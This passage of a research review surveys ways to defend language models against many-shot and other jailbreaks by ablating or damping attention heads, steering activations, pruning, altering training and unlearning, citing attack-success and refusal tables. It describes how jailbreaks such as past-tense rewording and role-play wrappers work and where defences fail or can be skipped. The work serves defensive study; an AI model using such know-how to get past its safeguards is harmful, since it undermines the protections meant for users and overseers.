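Nobody appears to have measured whether continuation heads are also induction heads or function-vector heads. Some overlap is plausible, because induction heads also continue patterns in text. But this jailbreak contains no examples or earlier answer to copy. The model only has to finish a reply already begun, and a head could help with that simply by keeping the text coherent.

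The comparison would be fairly easy to make, because Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of Llama 2 7B for both kinds of behaviour, and the chat version is the same network after further training. Researchers could look up the scores of the continuation heads, then zero those heads and see whether examples still improved the model's accuracy. The zeroing test matters more, because function-vector scores were very low throughout Llama 2 and might miss a real overlap. Until someone makes this comparison, the success of head competition steering is weak evidence for disabling in-context learning as a defence.

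### Full removal and partial damping

An appendix to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes experiments on jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play. The researchers suspected that the wrapper worked by drawing the model's attention away from the request. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the wrappers did draw attention away, but just as much when the model refused as when it complied. The heads' attention was therefore a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed.

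The researchers then used simple measures of each head's output to find candidates for removal, zeroed these on a training set of prompts, and selected the heads with the largest effect. On new jailbreak prompts, the unmodified model complied 74% of the time. Zeroing the selected heads reduced this substantially and kept the model's behaviour on harmless instructions close to normal, but the researchers call the intervention a coarse edit. Their harmless prompts were plain instructions, so the results don't show whether the model could still learn from examples.

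The researchers tried halving the output of heads, increasing it by half and doubling it, and in other tests shifted what the heads attended to. These partial changes had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance, even for heads whose complete removal mattered. This is a problem for developers who want to reduce in-context learning without disabling it, because halving a head's output may not halve its effect.

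Damping can work better than removal when a developer trains the amount of damping instead of choosing it by hand. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied a jailbreak that rewrites a harmful request in the past tense, as though it were a question about history. They traced which components influenced the model's answer and selected the heads that appeared in these traces only when the attack succeeded. They then compared zeroing these heads with multiplying each number in a head's output by its own fixed factor, learned in training. The table also shows how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful.

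| Model | Attack success: unmodified | Heads zeroed | Trained scaling | Harmless requests refused: unmodified | Heads zeroed | Trained scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 29% | 13% | 28.9% | 34.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 41% | 37% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 34% | 26% | 70.5% | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 22% | 17% | 43.5% | 45.1% | 48.8% |

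Zeroing random heads lowered attack success by only one or two percentage points, so the selected heads did contribute to the attack. But most attacks that had worked still worked with those heads removed, and Park and colleagues call plain removal insufficient. Trained scaling protected better but made Llama and Qwen refuse many more harmless requests, and it cut Gemma's MMLU score from 72.2% to 50.3%.

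In their full method, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model to refuse while the scaling was in place, then removed it. This reduced attack success to between 8% and 19% and restored Gemma's MMLU score. They describe the method as minimising unnecessary refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in Qwen's refusal rate on the harmless requests from 12.9% to 70.5%.

The heads they found seem to be specific to this jailbreak. A simple classifier could tell past tense from present with 77% accuracy using the output of one of them. A developer would therefore probably need a separate search for the heads that matter in many-shot attacks. Later training may also make any list of these heads out of date. When Park and colleagues repeated their search on the fine-tuned Llama, only one of the original heads was still linked to the attack.

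### Scaling that depends on the prompt

The same heads may be useful for harmless requests, which is a reason to damp them only when necessary. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, trained a scaling that varies with the text. At each token in the prompt, it multiplies the output of a selected head by

exp[λ g(q · w / √d + b)]

Here q is the head's query, a list of d numbers that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. Each head has its own learned w and b, g is a nonlinear function, and λ controls how strong the effect can be. A result below one weakens the head, and one above one strengthens it. Because the result depends on q, the method can damp a head during a jailbreak and leave it almost unchanged during an ordinary request.

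Obidov and colleagues tested this on five models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They trained the scaling on 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with the model's usual answers. Across nine types of attack, none of them many-shot, the models rejected 96.6% of harmful prompts on average, up from 71.2%. They still answered 97.7% of ordinary requests, and their average MMLU score did not fall.

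When the researchers trained fixed factors, the models answered about the same share of ordinary requests as with prompt-dependent ones, but rejected only 82.9% of the harmful prompts. In OpenChat 3.5, the rejection rate was 56.3% with fixed factors and 91.6% with prompt-dependent ones. This suggests that jailbreaks and ordinary requests use some of the same heads, so permanently removing heads would be a poor way to separate them.

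Protection also depended on changing many heads. Scaling 1% of them gave an average rejection rate of 81.7%, while scaling 20%, or about 205 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, gave 98.1%. Attackers who designed their prompts against the defended models still succeeded about 15% of the time.

A developer could try training this kind of scaling to counter many-shot attacks while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged on harmless lists of examples. If it worked, the model might keep its ordinary in-context learning. But the defence would then depend on the model distinguishing harmful examples from harmless ones, and an attacker could try to disguise the harmful ones. Disabling in-context learning altogether is meant to avoid that weakness.

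Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that some heads contribute to refusal, so removing the wrong heads can make a model less safe. Developers would need to test each intervention on plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks. If the weights are public, users can also leave out any scaling that the developer applies outside the weights.

### Activation steering against many-shot attacks

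Ackerman and Panickssery tested an internal intervention against many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. They used activation steering, rather than targeting particular heads, to try to change whom the model identified as the writer of the examples. If the model treated the invented assistant's replies as text from the user, it might not imitate them.

The researchers tried three steering directions. One came from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing. The second came from comparing the model's representations of the user and assistant labels, and the third from comparing its representations of the text under those labels. They added these directions at various layers and strengths, but every version either was too weak to reduce the attack or also disrupted normal processing of the context.

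*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) derived steering directions from several types of jailbreak and used them to prevent attacks, including attacks of types other than the one a direction came from. Many-shot attacks may be harder to stop this way. Bigelow and colleagues' model of belief updating implies that adding examples can outweigh any fixed amount of steering. If so, a long prompt would overcome weak steering, and making the steering stronger might distort everything else the model does.

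Ackerman and Panickssery considered the simpler explanation that the model treated these directions as noise because it had never seen them used in this way. They therefore added the directions during fine-tuning so that the model could learn to use them, and also tried arbitrary directions and ones learned in training. None of these reliably did better than the same fine-tuning without added directions. They also trained the model beforehand to identify the tokens marked as the assistant's. It learned to do this perfectly, but that did not help it refuse in many-shot attacks.

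The damage to normal processing is consistent with many-shot attacks and ordinary use of the context sharing a mechanism. It is not strong evidence that they do, because a large enough change to a model's representations can disrupt almost anything it does. Ackerman and Panickssery also did not report steering's effect on learning from harmless examples separately from its effect on reading facts or instructions. Their experiments do not show whether removing the heads that carry a task from the examples to the answer would stop the attack with less damage.

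## Pruning and altered training as ways to weaken in-context learning

Pruning and changes to training alter a model's weights, whereas ablation does not. Researchers have used both in studies of in-context learning, usually to make models cheaper or to find out how the ability develops. They don't appear to have tried many-shot attacks on the resulting models.

### General pruning removes facts first

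Developers mostly prune models to save memory and computing time. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested how pruning affects a model's ability to recall facts and to use its context. They pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters, mainly with SparseGPT, which runs a small sample of text through the model and removes weights from each layer while changing the layer's output as little as possible.

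Some questions came with no supporting text, so the model had to recall the answer from pretraining. Others came with a passage that contained the answer. In some cases the passage gave a made-up answer, which the model had to use instead of the true one. In the learning tasks, the prompt held 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label. The model had to work out the rule linking numbers to labels and use it to label a new set of numbers. The researchers generated the rules at random, so the model could not have memorised them.

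The table shows how much pruning was possible before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. The averages cover two OPT models and two LLaMA models, all from Meta.

| What the model had to do | Test | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | TriviaQA | 30% |
| | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in a passage | TriviaQA with passages | 50% |
| | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
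| Use a made-up answer from a passage | DissentQA | 70% |
| Learn a rule from examples | Linear classifier | 60% |
| | Small neural network | 60% |
| | Decision tree | 70% |

General pruning therefore damages factual recall before it damages the in-context learning that a defender wants to remove. A model that had lost half its weights would recall noticeably fewer facts but learn these rules from examples almost as well as before. In-context learning survived heavy pruning even when Jin and colleagues made the linear task harder by adding more numbers to each example. Reading the context and learning from examples also began to fail at similar levels of pruning, so no level stopped a model from learning a rule but left it able to use a passage. Losing facts might make some harmful answers less accurate, but it would affect harmless answers too.

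Using a smaller model had much the same effect as pruning. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with the 13-billion-parameter version reduced accuracy on recalled facts by more than 5%. With a passage in the prompt, even the 6.7-billion-parameter version stayed within 5% of the largest. These results can be consistent with the finding by Anil and colleagues that larger models learn faster from the prompt, because Jin and colleagues measured accuracy with a fixed number of examples. A smaller or pruned model could still have a lower exponent.

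Jin and colleagues conclude that a relatively small share of the weights is responsible for in-context learning, but their experiment shows only that the 30% to 40% of weights left after pruning are enough for it. If a model has several ways to learn from examples, deleting those weights and keeping the others might not remove the ability. In separate tests, the researchers pruned only the attention layers of LLaMA 13B or only its feed-forward layers. Both kinds seemed equally important for learning the linear rule, so a developer could not simply prune one kind. Recalling facts depended more on the feed-forward layers.

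Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on newer models, though some later results fit it. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fitted curves to the decline in performance as pruning increased. Reasoning declined more slowly than text prediction, with an exponent of about 0.22 compared with about 0.73, and models still reasoned well with half their weights removed. However, reasoning tasks don't test learning from examples on its own.

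*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that seemed redundant on a benchmark. The models then reproduced far fewer memorised passages, while their benchmark performance held up or improved. Removing random heads sometimes reduced memorisation further, but it did much more damage. It raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10 to 147. Pruning careful enough to keep a model useful therefore seems to spare its use of the context, while careless pruning damages its other abilities too.

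### Deleting neurons that encourage copying

Targeted pruning can even improve in-context learning. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) studied copying errors, in which a model repeats an answer from the examples instead of applying the pattern. In one prompt, the examples pair "Dolphin" with 2 and "Beautiful" with 5, the number of vowels in each word, and the model must give the number for "Octopus". The correct answer is 3, so a model that answers 2 or 5 has made a copying error. In an earlier version of the paper, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) found that such errors made up most of the mistakes of three small models on three simple tasks.

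The researchers suspected that a few neurons, the individual units within a layer, encourage copying on many different tasks. To find them, they wrote 300 vowel-counting prompts with two examples each, in which the correct number never appeared among the examples. They looked at the prompts where the model copied a wrong answer, and scored each neuron by a method called integrated gradients:

score = Σ_i (w/m) Σ_r ∂|P(y_i) − P(ŷ)| / ∂w

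Here w stands for the neuron's weights, y_i is an answer from the examples and ŷ is the correct answer. The calculation scales the neuron's weights up from zero to their normal size in m = 20 steps, numbered r. At each step, it measures how much a small change in the weights affects the gap between the probabilities of the copied answer and the correct one. A neuron with a high total has a large influence on whether the model copies an answer from the examples.

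Ali and colleagues then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in a layer, one block of the network at a time, and kept whichever version did best on another 100 vowel-counting prompts. They tested that version on 18 other tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, with one to four examples. Accuracy usually rose, and any drops were small. This held for several families of transformers and for Mamba, which has a different architecture.

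The researchers explain the improvement with task vectors, which are similar to function vectors. Without the deleted neurons, the models produced task vectors that represented the task better. The neurons had apparently been making it harder for the models to recognise the pattern, so removing them let the models use the examples more effectively.

Some of the improvement comes from the researchers keeping the pruned version that learned best from examples. A defender could instead search for the version that learned worst. But their result is a reason not to delete components just because they seem to take part in in-context learning. A model that copies less and recognises patterns better might even be easier to attack.

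The name "copying neurons" may also be misleading. Pruning improved three Llama models on every type of task in the ICLEval benchmark, including tasks that require exact copying. The models could still copy without the deleted neurons, which seem to have caused copying when it was inappropriate.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues weakened copying with a method called HAPAX, which excludes some tokens from the training loss. If a pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the text, the second token of the repeated pair doesn't count. In "Ada Lovelace met Ada Lovelace", the model still reads the whole text but gets no training signal from the second "Lovelace", which an induction head could predict by copying.

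Researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. They then tested whether the models could continue a random sequence the second time it appeared. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain this, because a control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random performed almost as well as the normal model. After 5,000 steps, the control model was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

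A stricter variant also excluded repeated pairs whose tokens were only similar, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, and accuracy on random sequences was 89% lower than the normal model's.

The researchers gave all three models five examples of each of 34 abstractive tasks. In many of these tasks, the correct answer could appear among the examples by chance, so a model could succeed by copying it. They therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on these tasks and results from some individual tasks.

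| Test | Normal model | HAPAX | Stricter variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 abstractive tasks, ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| The same tasks, answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Judging sentiment, ordinary examples | 64.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Judging sentiment, answer kept out of the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Picking the first of three items | 94.9% | 19.1% | 30.7% |
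| Finding a person's name in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% | 25.8% |
| Answering a question about a passage | 14.5% | 5.4% | 8.5% |

HAPAX training suppressed copying but did not suppress learning a task from examples. When the answer was kept out of the examples, 28 of the 34 tasks showed a statistically significant difference between HAPAX and normal training, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of them. With ordinary examples, it did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with significant differences. The stricter variant beat the normal model on 16 of 26 such tasks when the answer was kept out, but on only 7 of 24 with ordinary examples.

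Some of the HAPAX model's advantage may come from the test itself. Every answer in the test's examples was wrong, so a model that avoids repeating words from its prompt is less likely to copy a wrong answer. That would explain the reversal on sentiment. But the HAPAX model also did better at forming the past tense (78.2% against 55.3%), and this gap was the same under both tests, so avoiding repeated answers probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

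The last three rows of the table are the most worrying for a defender, because those tasks require the model to take something from the prompt. On such tasks, HAPAX training reduced accuracy in all but one of the cases where the difference was significant. Şahin and colleagues also found that function-vector heads still formed and mattered for abstractive tasks.

The models were small, had no safety training and often had low accuracy, especially at translating words. Each prompt also had only five examples, so the results don't show what would happen with hundreds. But on most tasks, all three models did better with five examples than with one. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

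### Attempts to suppress the circuit directly

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads more directly. In one attempt, they added a penalty to the training loss whenever heads attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, as induction heads do. This weakened the attention pattern, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads had learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position.

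In another attempt, whenever a head had a high induction score, they replaced its weights with random ones and continued training. The model ended up with more induction heads than normal training would have produced. When they also reset the optimiser's records for those heads, which determine how training updates the weights, training stalled and the induction scores rose in every head.

These attempts failed because copying still reduced the loss on ordinary text, so training kept producing ways to do it. A developer who removed in-context learning from a finished model could face the same problem after any further training on such text. A low induction score would be weak evidence that the removal had lasted, because the model that learned to copy from a neighbouring position also scored low.

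HAPAX training also made the models harder to disable by ablation. In the normal model, removing the two strongest previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with the information they need, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The same ablation reduced accuracy less in the HAPAX model and less still in the stricter variant. The researchers suggest these models learned to use the context in ways that depended less on a few heads.

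Training with extra copying seems to spread the ability out too. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial snippets. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same or reverse order. They added the most snippets at the start of training and gradually reduced them to none. Every model of a given size received the same amount of computation, so any snippets replaced some ordinary text.

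The snippets made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve learning from examples. Among models with 1 billion parameters, the best snippet-trained model averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks with a few examples, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on ordinary text. Of these models, the one trained only on ordinary text did best on simpler tasks, such as changing capital letters or choosing an item from a list.

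Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This did more damage than removing random heads, and the largest relative drop was in the models trained only on ordinary text. In-context learning in those models depended more on these heads, while training on the snippets had produced redundant ones. A developer hoping to remove in-context learning after training would prefer it to depend on a few heads, and in both studies normal training came closer to producing this than altered training did.

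### In-context learning that fades during training

In some small models, in-context learning disappears without any attempt to remove it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A model could therefore copy the label from a matching image or store all the labels in its weights.

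Singh and colleagues tested which method a model was using by giving it prompts in which they had randomly relabelled two characters as 0 and 1. Only a model that used the examples could do better than chance. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later declined, while the training loss continued to fall. The model had gradually switched to labels stored in its weights. Most of their experiments ran for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

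In-context learning also faded in deeper models and in models trained on clusters of token embeddings from LLaMA instead of images. An embedding is the list of numbers a network first uses to represent a token. The fading was slower in wider models, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the two methods compete for space in the network. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) attribute the fading to "strategy coopetition", meaning that the methods both compete and cooperate. If the two methods share components, removing one could also harm the other.

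Long training is unlikely to make in-context learning fade in a large language model by accident. The fading slowed when there were more characters to learn, or when some were moderately more common than others. Language similarly has an enormous vocabulary in which most words are rare. The fading also seemed to stop when the researchers penalised large weights, as developers often do in training. A developer could leave out the penalty or make the data more repetitive, but either change might make the model worse in other ways.

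Small artificial experiments like this are good at showing causes because the researchers control the data. They show that a transformer can lose in-context learning even though it would still work on the training data. But they can't show that a language model would lose it, and Singh and colleagues say the lack of tests on large language models is perhaps their most significant limitation. In most of the tests, their models had about 1,600 characters to memorise, but a language model can't memorise everything in advance because ordinary text keeps introducing new names, definitions and patterns. The image task also involves copying a label from the prompt, so the loss of in-context learning on it is weak evidence about abstractive tasks or many-shot attacks.

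Anand and colleagues found a similar decline in models trained on real text, but only in the part of the ability that still works when the tokens are completely unfamiliar, which they call structural in-context learning. A person can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing either invented word. The researchers put random embeddings into sentences of this form and tested whether a probe could tell nouns from adjectives using the internal representations of BERT, an older language model. The probe's accuracy rose early in BERT's training and then fell to chance. They also saw this kind of decline in Pythia 1.4B.

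This decline would not protect a model from many-shot attacks, because attackers write in familiar words. In BERT, the use of context for familiar words faded much more slowly, and in the researchers' artificial experiments it often did not disappear at all.

Anand and colleagues then trained models with deliberate forgetting, which repeatedly resets the embeddings. This preserves in-context learning, because a model that keeps losing what it has stored about individual words has to rely on the rest of the sentence. With forgetting throughout training, their artificial models always used the context rather than stored information. When the resets stopped partway through training, the models used stored information for common words and the context for rare ones. By changing how long the forgetting lasted, the researchers could roughly control how much the models relied on each.

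That is some of the clearest evidence that a developer can adjust how much a model relies on its context. But the models were mostly small, and their task used only two types of word. The method controls whether a model relies on what it has stored about a word, whereas a many-shot attack changes how the model responds to a request whose words it has already learned. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 to handle unfamiliar tokens on a simple logic task, which again strengthened the ability instead of removing it.

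### Collapse after a change of language

Full-sized language models can quickly lose much of their in-context learning when developers train them on a new kind of text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) took models trained mostly on English and continued their pretraining in Basque for 10,000 steps. They used only Basque text in some runs and included 20% English text in others.

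They measured in-context learning with a test called Copain, which uses lists of numbers or letters and no instructions. In one task, each example gives three numbers followed by the largest, and the model has to give the largest number in a new list. When Llama 2 7B was trained on only Basque text, its accuracy dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, then partly recovered. The table shows accuracy before and after the whole training run.

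| Model | Before | After Basque only | After Basque and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 43.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.2% | 29.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.9% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 41.2% | 42.0% |

Picking a random item from each list would score about 31% on Copain. Llama 2 7B scored lower than that after training on Basque alone, so it must often have given answers that were not in the list. The collapse may therefore reflect a lost ability to copy or to follow the format as much as a failure to work out the rule. Every correct answer in Copain appears in the prompt, so the test doesn't measure how the training affected abstractive tasks.

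Perplexity, the usual measure of training progress, did not reveal the damage. Llama 2 7B ended with nearly the same perplexity on Basque text whether or not its training included English. But its average accuracy on Basque multiple-choice tests rose from 27.4% to 34.1% with English and only to 28.9% without it. On mathematics problems in Basque, it scored 9.6% with English and 1.9% without it. The multiple-choice prompts contained examples, so Elhady and colleagues attribute the poor results to the loss of in-context learning.

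The damage probably affected more than one mechanism. When Llama 2 7B was trained without English, its weights moved further from their original values in the first ten steps than they did in the entire run with English. The researchers used base models, which have no safety training to lose. In a chat model, a change that large might weaken refusals along with in-context learning, and the model could then answer harmful requests without any examples.

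This collapse would also be hard to cause on purpose in a newer model. Llama 3.1 8B, which could already predict Basque well, lost almost nothing. A developer would need text very different from anything the model had seen, and current models have seen text in many languages.

Llama 2 7B recovered some of its lost accuracy while still training only on Basque. The loss was also easy to prevent. When English was included in just the first 1,000 steps, the model still scored 42.9% on Copain at the end of training. Repeatedly averaging the new weights with earlier ones worked about as well, without any English.

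## Unlearning, model editing and recovery by fine-tuning

Unlearning and model editing change a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge, such as someone's private details or the steps for making a weapon. In-context learning is a much broader target. Nobody appears to have unlearned it to stop an attack, although one experiment on training data came close to unlearning it. Unlearning facts or programming skills often damages other abilities, and fine-tuning often reverses the unlearning, so a developer trying to remove in-context learning would face both problems.

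### How unlearning works

Unlearning usually starts with the developer collecting a forget set, which contains what the model should no longer produce, and a retain set, on which its answers should stay the same (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*).

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on a text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested a version called gradient difference, which also protects the retain set:

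loss = −loss(forget set) + λ × loss(retain set)

Here λ sets the strength of the protection. Lowering this combined loss makes the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. The loss on the forget set can rise without limit, so the first term can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal representations instead. In simplified form, it minimises

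loss = ‖h(forget) − c u‖² + λ ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the representation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's representation of the same text, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. The first term pushes the representation of forbidden text towards a meaningless vector, which later layers can't use. The second keeps the representation of other text where it was.

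A third method is selective pruning. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ranked the neurons of small models by how differently they responded to one concept, such as place names, compared with other concepts. They then set the weights of the top half to zero.

### How editing rewrites a fact

Locate-and-edit methods replace a single fact in a model. For example, a developer could use the best known of them, ROME (rank-one model editing), to make a model answer that the Louvre is in Madrid.

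1. The developer adds random noise to the representation of "Louvre" until the model stops answering "Paris", then restores the original representation in one place at a time. The places where this brings back "Paris" carry the fact. They are mostly feed-forward blocks in the middle layers.
2. ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these blocks as a lookup table. The subject produces a list of numbers k*, called a key, and the matrix turns it into a value, Wk*, which carries information about the subject.
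3. The developer searches for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Madrid".
4. ROME then changes the matrix so that the key k* produces v*:

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*]

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by k* gives W′k* = v*, so the edit works for the chosen subject. For any other key k, the output changes by (v* − Wk*) times the fraction (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. This fraction is small for most other subjects but rarely zero, so side effects can build up over many edits.

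ROME needs a fixed subject, and in-context learning doesn't have one. The examples in a prompt can be about anything, and the pattern the model picks up from them may be new. No single key stands for "learn from examples", so a developer would have to change the components that move information between tokens, which has the same problems as removing attention heads.

Developers can also use ordinary fine-tuning to change the facts a model has learned, but this is less precise. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found that fine-tuning on new facts lowered scores for following instructions, reasoning and coding by 35 points on average. They then kept the model close to its original answers on a set of general instructions while it learned the facts. Across three model families, this reduced the average decline on five general benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4. Much of the damage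 therefore seems avoidable if training explicitly protects other abilities.

### A forget set for in-context learning

No obvious set of documents teaches in-context learning, so the closest equivalent to a forget set is a collection of prompts in which examples help. Raising the loss on the correct answers would be a poor way to use these prompts. For example, making "Cairo" less likely after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" might teach the model to forget Egypt's capital rather than to ignore the examples.

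A better target would be the model's own answer without the examples. The developer could minimise

loss = D[p_new(answer | examples, question), p_old(answer | question)] + λ D[p_new(answer | document, question), p_old(answer | document, question)]

where D is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the original and the changed model. The first term trains the model to answer as though the examples were absent, which is what a flat attack curve requires. The second preserves its use of documents. Nobody appears to have tried this. One likely weakness is that the model might learn to ignore only the kinds of example in its training. Another is that an attacker could present harmful examples as a document, which is the kind of input the second term protects.

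Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, weakened the ability by changing the training text. They suspected that models learn it from parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar pattern. One of their passages contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a small model for one step on earlier phrases and measured the effect on a later one:

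strength = log p_after(x | c) − log p_before(x | c)

Here x is the last token of the later phrase and c is the text before it. If the training step makes x more likely, the phrases probably follow the same pattern. The researchers replaced x with a random token in the strongest pairs, so the earlier phrase no longer helped predict the later one. They then continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

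The table gives accuracy above chance, in percentage points, averaged over prompts with 64, 96 and 128 examples.

| GPT-2 model | Test | Normal text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million parameters | Nine tasks | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| | Copying only | 29.6 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| 744 million parameters | Nine tasks | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| | Copying only | 41.0 | 46.6 | 13.1 |
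| 1.6 billion parameters | Nine tasks | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |
| | Copying only | 29.4 | 30.4 | 5.5 |

Across all four sizes of GPT-2, breaking the parallel structures reduced in-context learning by 51%, compared with 1.5% for random replacement. The models did not become worse at the tasks themselves. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the largest model scored 62.4% and its control scored 62.1%. A defender would want a model like this, which can still do a task but benefits less from examples of it in the prompt.

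However, the two largest models kept more than 60% of their in-context learning. Copying, which is close to reading the context, declined more than the average task. It fell by 82% even when Chen and colleagues left phrases with repeated wording intact and broke only the other parallel structures. They also averaged over three prompt lengths, so we can't tell whether each added example had less effect or the models started from a lower level.

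Their measure of strength might also be useful for gradient routing, a method described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Gradient routing encourages a network to learn an unwanted ability in one part, which the developer can delete after training. A developer could try sending the gradients from tokens that complete parallel structures to such a part. But these structures include punctuation, grammar, text formats and facts about the world, so the deleted part might contain much more than the ability to learn from examples.

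### Removing a programming skill

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove a skill rather than a set of facts. They applied unlearning methods to Qwen3-8B to stop it from writing Perl programs, and tested its programs by running them. They required that the success rates for Python and Bash each fall by less than 10 percentage points, and that the negative log-likelihood of general text rise by less than 0.05.

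Applying RMU to all 36 layers made the model's Perl skill decline slowly and then collapse. In one closely monitored run, the model initially solved 94% of the Perl problems, but its success rate later fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. A developer would find it hard to stop training at a chosen success rate during such a fast drop. Of five further runs with an automatic stopping rule, three damaged the model's Bash skill too much before its Perl skill had fallen far enough. When Bash was added to the retain set, all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

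Changing a single layer gave more control. All five runs removed about half of the skill, as intended, without exceeding the limits on damage. But fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. None of the four other methods tested, which first try to locate the relevant weights or features, was clearly better than RMU without such a search.

In-context learning would probably be harder to isolate than knowledge of Perl. A developer removing Perl can test the few closely related languages one by one. Learning from examples may share mechanisms with following a format, continuing a conversation and using a document, so a developer removing it would have far more abilities to protect and might not think of all of them.

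### Damage to the use of the prompt

Unlearning can damage a model's ability to use information in its prompt, which is the ability a defender most needs to preserve. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) took two models that had learned facts about invented authors and applied unlearning to 5% of those facts. They then asked the models about the unlearned facts with the correct answer in the prompt. On Gemma 2B, the six unlearning methods reduced performance on this test by 15.5% to 100%.

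The researchers suggest that penalising the forgotten text also affects the representations that the model uses to read it. They added a term to the unlearning loss:

context term = average of KL[p_new(· | question, context), p_old(· | question, context)]

The KL term keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt supplies the fact. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The table gives an AI judge's scores, from 0 to 1, for responses to prompts that contained the answer. NPO is a variant of gradient ascent that lowers the probability of an answer relative to the original model. UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted answers.

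| Model | Method | Ordinary unlearning | With the context term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | NPO | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| | RMU | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| | UNDIAL | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| | RMU | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| | UNDIAL | 0.97 | 0.98 |

After RMU, Gemma answered with strings of repeated syllables even though the prompt contained the answer. The context term fixed this with little effect on forgetting, as Gemma's score rose only from 0.00 to 0.01 when the prompt did not contain the answer.

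This experiment concerns the use of forgotten facts, so it doesn't show that unlearning harms reading in general. But it suggests a risk in unlearning in-context learning. If penalising a few facts disrupts prompts that contain them, penalising lists of examples might disrupt prompts that contain tables, forms or earlier turns of a conversation. The repair is encouraging because it explicitly preserved one use of the prompt, but a developer would have to do the same for every use that matters.

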